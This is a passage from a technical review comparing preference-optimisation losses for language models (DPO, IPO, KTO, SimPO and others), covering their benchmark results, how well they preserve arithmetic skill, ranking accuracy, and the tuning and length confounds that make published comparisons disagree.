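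Better labels often made more difference than a better loss. Relabelling with ArmoRM raised DPO's score by 7.9 points and IPO's by 11.2, while SimPO led DPO by 5.5 points in the relabelled run. The team concludes that the losses perform more similarly when the starting model is strong and the data is good. That holds for the four best methods on Arena-Hard, which finished within 1.5 points of one another, but not for AlpacaEval 2 as a whole, where the gap between the best and worst trained models grew from 18 points to 20 after relabelling.

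### Chat scores against arithmetic

The same models were also tested on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. None of the preference data was chosen to teach mathematics, so these scores mostly show how well each loss preserved the models' existing mathematical skill.

| Method | SFT term | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct, relabelled | Llama-3-Base | Mistral-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 68.7 | 68.7 | 46.3 | 28.1 |
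| RRHF | Yes | 66.1 | 58.7 | 44.3 | 4.8 |
| SLiC-HF | Yes | 66.6 | 68.2 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| CPO | Yes | 67.4 | 67.8 | 46.9 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | Yes | 64.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 42.2 |
| DPO | No | 49.8 | 54.5 | 38.7 | 21.8 |
| IPO | No | 58.2 | 56.3 | 22.7 | 27.1 |
| KTO | No | 57.0 | 66.4 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| SimPO | No | 50.7 | 55.7 | 31.5 | 22.2 |

In all three Llama-3 columns, every loss with an SFT term scored higher than DPO, IPO and SimPO. The implicit KL control in DPO and IPO did not prevent large drops in arithmetic skill, including a 19-point drop under DPO. The four losses with an SFT term also use no reference model, but this is unlikely to explain their advantage, because SimPO uses none either and did about as badly as DPO.

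The results are less consistent on Mistral. Mistral-Base nearly lost the skill when trained with RRHF, even though RRHF includes an SFT term, but did well with KTO, which has none. On Mistral-Instruct, all the methods scored between 35% and 40%.

The losses with an SFT term may have preserved arithmetic partly by changing the model less. On Llama-3-Instruct, they also gained the least on AlpacaEval 2. Adding an SFT term to SimPO in the relabelled set-up raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7 to 41.4. Lowering SimPO's learning rate also improved arithmetic and made chat slightly worse. A fair test of the SFT term would therefore compare it with a lower learning rate at the same chat score.

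### With and without an SFT stage

An SFT stage before preference training can also affect the comparison. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. One set of models first went through SFT on chat data, and the other started from the pretrained model.

| Method | MT-Bench, SFT stage | MT-Bench, no SFT stage | GSM8K, SFT stage | GSM8K, no SFT stage |
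|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | 30.6 | 36.0 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | 31.3 | 19.9 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | 27.9 | 34.2 |

Saeidi and colleagues write that KTO did best on MT-Bench, but in their results DPO scored slightly higher when there was an SFT stage. In a third test, on a released chat model, IPO led with 7.60, compared with 7.51 for both DPO and KTO. These gaps are too small to matter. The differences were large without the SFT stage, when DPO lost almost two points and IPO about three, while KTO and CPO lost little.

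A pretrained model has not learned to answer as an assistant, so staying close to it is a poor way to learn to chat. DPO and IPO measure change from this model, whereas CPO has no reference model and trains directly on the preferred responses. *SimPO* gives a similar explanation for why a smaller $\beta$ improved chat scores on Mistral-Base even though the policy moved further from the reference model.

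KTO does not fit this account so easily, because it uses a reference model and has no SFT term. Its loss treats each response separately, so it can keep raising the probability of a good response after a bad one has become unlikely. In DPO, the gradients on both responses shrink together as the margin between them grows. This difference might explain KTO's result, but the experiment did not test it.

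IPO's poor result may also come from the choice of $\tau$. All four methods used $\beta=0.1$, which for IPO means $\tau=0.1$. When a preference is close to even, DPO's optimal margin at 0.1 is about four times IPO's, so using the same value for both keeps IPO much closer to the reference model. Averaging log-probabilities instead of summing them would also change IPO's effective $\tau$.

The amount of training data can also affect the comparison. All four methods scored best on MT-Bench with between 1,000 and 10,000 of the dataset's 63,000 pairs. A comparison after one full pass may therefore reflect how quickly each method declines as well as how good it can become.

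### Taking the losses apart

Instead of comparing whole methods, one can test their components. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sorted the differences between more than ten DPO variants into seven:

- dividing log-probabilities by length
- the function applied to the margin, such as DPO's logistic or IPO's square
- a required margin between the two responses
- the choice of reference policy
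- a weight that varies with the prompt
- rejection sampling, which changes how the training pairs are selected
- an SFT term

The RainbowPO paper rates four of the seven components as useful. Its final method, also called RainbowPO, uses length normalisation, a modified reference policy and prompt-dependent weights, but no SFT term. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9 to 51.7. Because AlpacaEval 2 measures chat, this result is weak evidence about which components would preserve arithmetic.

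The team tuned DPO and IPO separately and found that DPO's logistic function did better. Separate tuning is a fairer test than giving both losses the same $\beta$. The result suggests that IPO's protection against label overfitting had no visible benefit in ordinary chat training.

Adding a required margin $\gamma$ to DPO made results steadily worse, although SimPO's paper had found that a margin helps SimPO. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by treating SimPO's margin as a substitute for the reference model. Length-normalised DPO already contains a margin of its own, because its loss can be written as

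$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(p_w-p_l)-\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}=\beta\big(p_w^{\mathrm{ref}}-p_l^{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the average log-probability per token. SimPO replaces $\gamma_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which differs for every pair, with one constant. In the running example at $\beta=2$, DPO's built-in margin is 0.8 for R1 over R3 but −0.4 for R1 over R2, because the reference model prefers R2. DPO thus asks for less on exactly the pair that the reference model gets wrong. SimPO with $\gamma=1$ would ask for the same positive gap on both.

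The effect of length normalisation also varies between setups. *SimPO* reports that adding it to DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 15.1 to 21.0 on Mistral-Base, close to SimPO's 21.5, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 on Mistral-Instruct. The recorded UltraFeedback pairs used for the Base model have a strong length bias, while the pairs that the Instruct model wrote itself have similar lengths. Length normalisation corrects for this bias but may do harm on data without it.

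### Whether the models learn the ranking

DPO's negative built-in margin raises a more basic doubt, which is whether these losses teach a model to rank responses at all. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which

$$\pi(y_w\mid x)\ge\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

This test differs from checking whether the log-ratio margin $h$ is positive. In the running example, R1 over R2 has a positive margin but fails this test.

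The table gives results for four released models on AlpacaFarm, a set of human preferences. The last column is the accuracy a model would reach if it perfectly optimised the DPO or RLHF objective, calculated from the votes of several raters. This accuracy is the median over a range of $\beta$ and applies to total log-probabilities.

| Model | Total log-probability | Average per token | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
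| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The totals fall below 50% at least partly because people often prefer longer responses, which have lower totals. But even the averages are barely better than guessing. *SimPO* also found that the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half the pairs in DPO's training data.

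Chen and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and tracked the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of these pairs. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs already in the right order.

The reason follows from the definition of the margin. Let $c$ be the size of the reference model's error on a pair. With the prompt omitted,

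$$c=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w),\qquad \log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)=h-c$$

The policy ranks the responses correctly only once $h$ reaches $c$. For DPO, this means the loss must be $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or less. For R1 and R2, $c$ is 2, so at $\beta=0.1$ the loss must fall to 0.598. It starts at 0.693 and is now 0.621. Longer responses make this much harder. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.25 per token in the wrong direction, $c$ is 50 and the loss must fall below 0.007.

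Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, whose bounded target creates an extra difficulty. If the target, $1/(2\tau)$, is smaller than $c$, a policy with zero loss still has the pair in the wrong order. The order can therefore be right at the target only if

$$\tau\le\frac{1}{2c}$$

For R1 and R2, that means a $\tau$ of 0.25 or less.

| $\tau$ | Target margin | R1's log-probability minus R2's, at the target | Probability of R1 relative to R2 |
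|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | +3 | 20 times |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.37 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.22 times |

Training on all three pairs from the example lowers the best margin between R1 and R2 to $1/(3\tau)$, so $\tau$ would have to be 0.167 or less. For the 200-token responses above, training on a single pair would require a $\tau$ of 0.01. IPO therefore cannot correct large errors in the reference model's order while keeping strong KL control, as expected of a loss designed to keep the policy near that model.

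RRHF and SimPO compare the policy's own probabilities, so they penalise a wrong order, and RRHF improved the ranking of held-out pairs in its original experiments. But better ranking does not guarantee better writing. During DPO training on Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out data was still improving. Raising SimPO's margin also improved ranking steadily, while the win rate rose and then fell. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

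### Why the tables disagree

Teams rarely tune losses equally, even when they try to be fair. If the *SimPO* team tried every combination in its stated ranges, it tested 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a lucky result. In the relabelled run, SimPO used $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=3$, both well outside those ranges.

The hyperparameter ranges can also rule out some kinds of training. The smallest SFT weight tried for RRHF was 0.1. If the code followed the printed formula, which sums the SFT term over tokens, then even at that weight the SFT term would outweigh the ranking term by a factor of 20 on a 200-token response. Every RRHF run would then have been mostly imitation, and its low chat scores would be weak evidence about the ranking loss.

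Correcting for response length can reverse the ranking of two methods. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO's answers to AlpacaEval 2 were 79% longer than DPO's. CPO had the higher raw win rate, 28.8% to 24.9%, but DPO had the higher length-corrected win rate, 26.8% to 23.8%. CPO came first on Arena-Hard, which did not correct for length. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for 13-billion-parameter models, win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers.

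The ranking of methods can also depend on the judge. *SimPO* reports MT-Bench scores from both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. On Llama-3-Instruct, GPT-4 Turbo rated DPO slightly above KTO (7.0 to 6.9), while GPT-4 rated KTO above DPO (8.2 to 8.0). MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and *SimPO* describes it as poor at separating methods. AlpacaEval 2 has a different weakness, because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent.

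Papers can report different scores for the same model even before preference training. Zhao and colleagues give Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of 22.9, while the *SimPO* paper gives it 26.0. That 3-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between losses, so a ranking that combines scores from separate papers is unreliable.

### A 2026 test at several model sizes

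A more recent comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Li trained Qwen2.5 chat models with one shared code base, intending the offline methods to differ only in their loss. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K problems, and the SFT runs imitated the dataset's worked solutions. The scores are percentages of GSM8K test problems solved, so they don't depend on a judge's preferences.

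| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst of these methods on the two smaller models and the best on the largest. SFT beat every offline preference loss at 1.5 billion parameters but added almost nothing at 7 billion. This fits the earlier finding that imitation helps most when the starting model has not yet learned the task well.

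The reversal partly reflects how the models formatted their answers, because the main scores count an answer only if it has the expected format. With a more lenient scorer, the 9-point gap between SimPO and SFT at 7 billion parameters almost disappears, as SimPO falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9 and SFT rises by 3.9 to about 80.3. Format had a much larger effect at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one.

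The ranking of the top methods is also uncertain. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is about 26 of 1,319 problems. A software fault had made runs with different random seeds identical. Li fixed it and repeated tests on the 1.5B and 3B models, and DPO's score at 3B had a standard deviation of 2 points. The 7B results for SFT, DPO and SimPO still show zero spread, so each is in effect a single run.

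Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. After correction for multiple tests, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The other variants may still differ from DPO, because a strict test with five runs per method can detect only large differences. Even ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant. ORPO's average of 53.9% is close to the 54.4% from SFT alone, so its SFT term may account for most of its gain over DPO.

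SimPO's poor result at this size may come from its settings. Li lists $\beta=0.1$ and a SimPO margin of 0.5, whereas the SimPO team recommends a $\beta$ of at least 2. If SimPO also used 0.1, its target gap in log-probability per token would be 5, compared with 0.25 at $\beta=2$. IPO and DPO also shared the same $\beta$, which created the same imbalance as in the tests by Saeidi and colleagues.

Li concludes that the choice of loss matters far less than model size or a switch to online training, and estimates that the loss makes a difference of about one point. That estimate excludes SimPO, and DPO, IPO and KTO alone differed by up to 3 points at 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence for online training is also mixed. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, reached 58.0% on the 1.5B model without a KL penalty, the best result at that size, but two related methods, also without the penalty, reached only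 39.6% and 5.2%.

Outside GSM8K, the differences between the 1.5B models were tiny. SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and SGRPO finished within 0.54 points of one another on the harder MATH problems, and SimPO moved from last place to second. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the trained models finished within half a point of one another and within 0.3 points of the untrained model.
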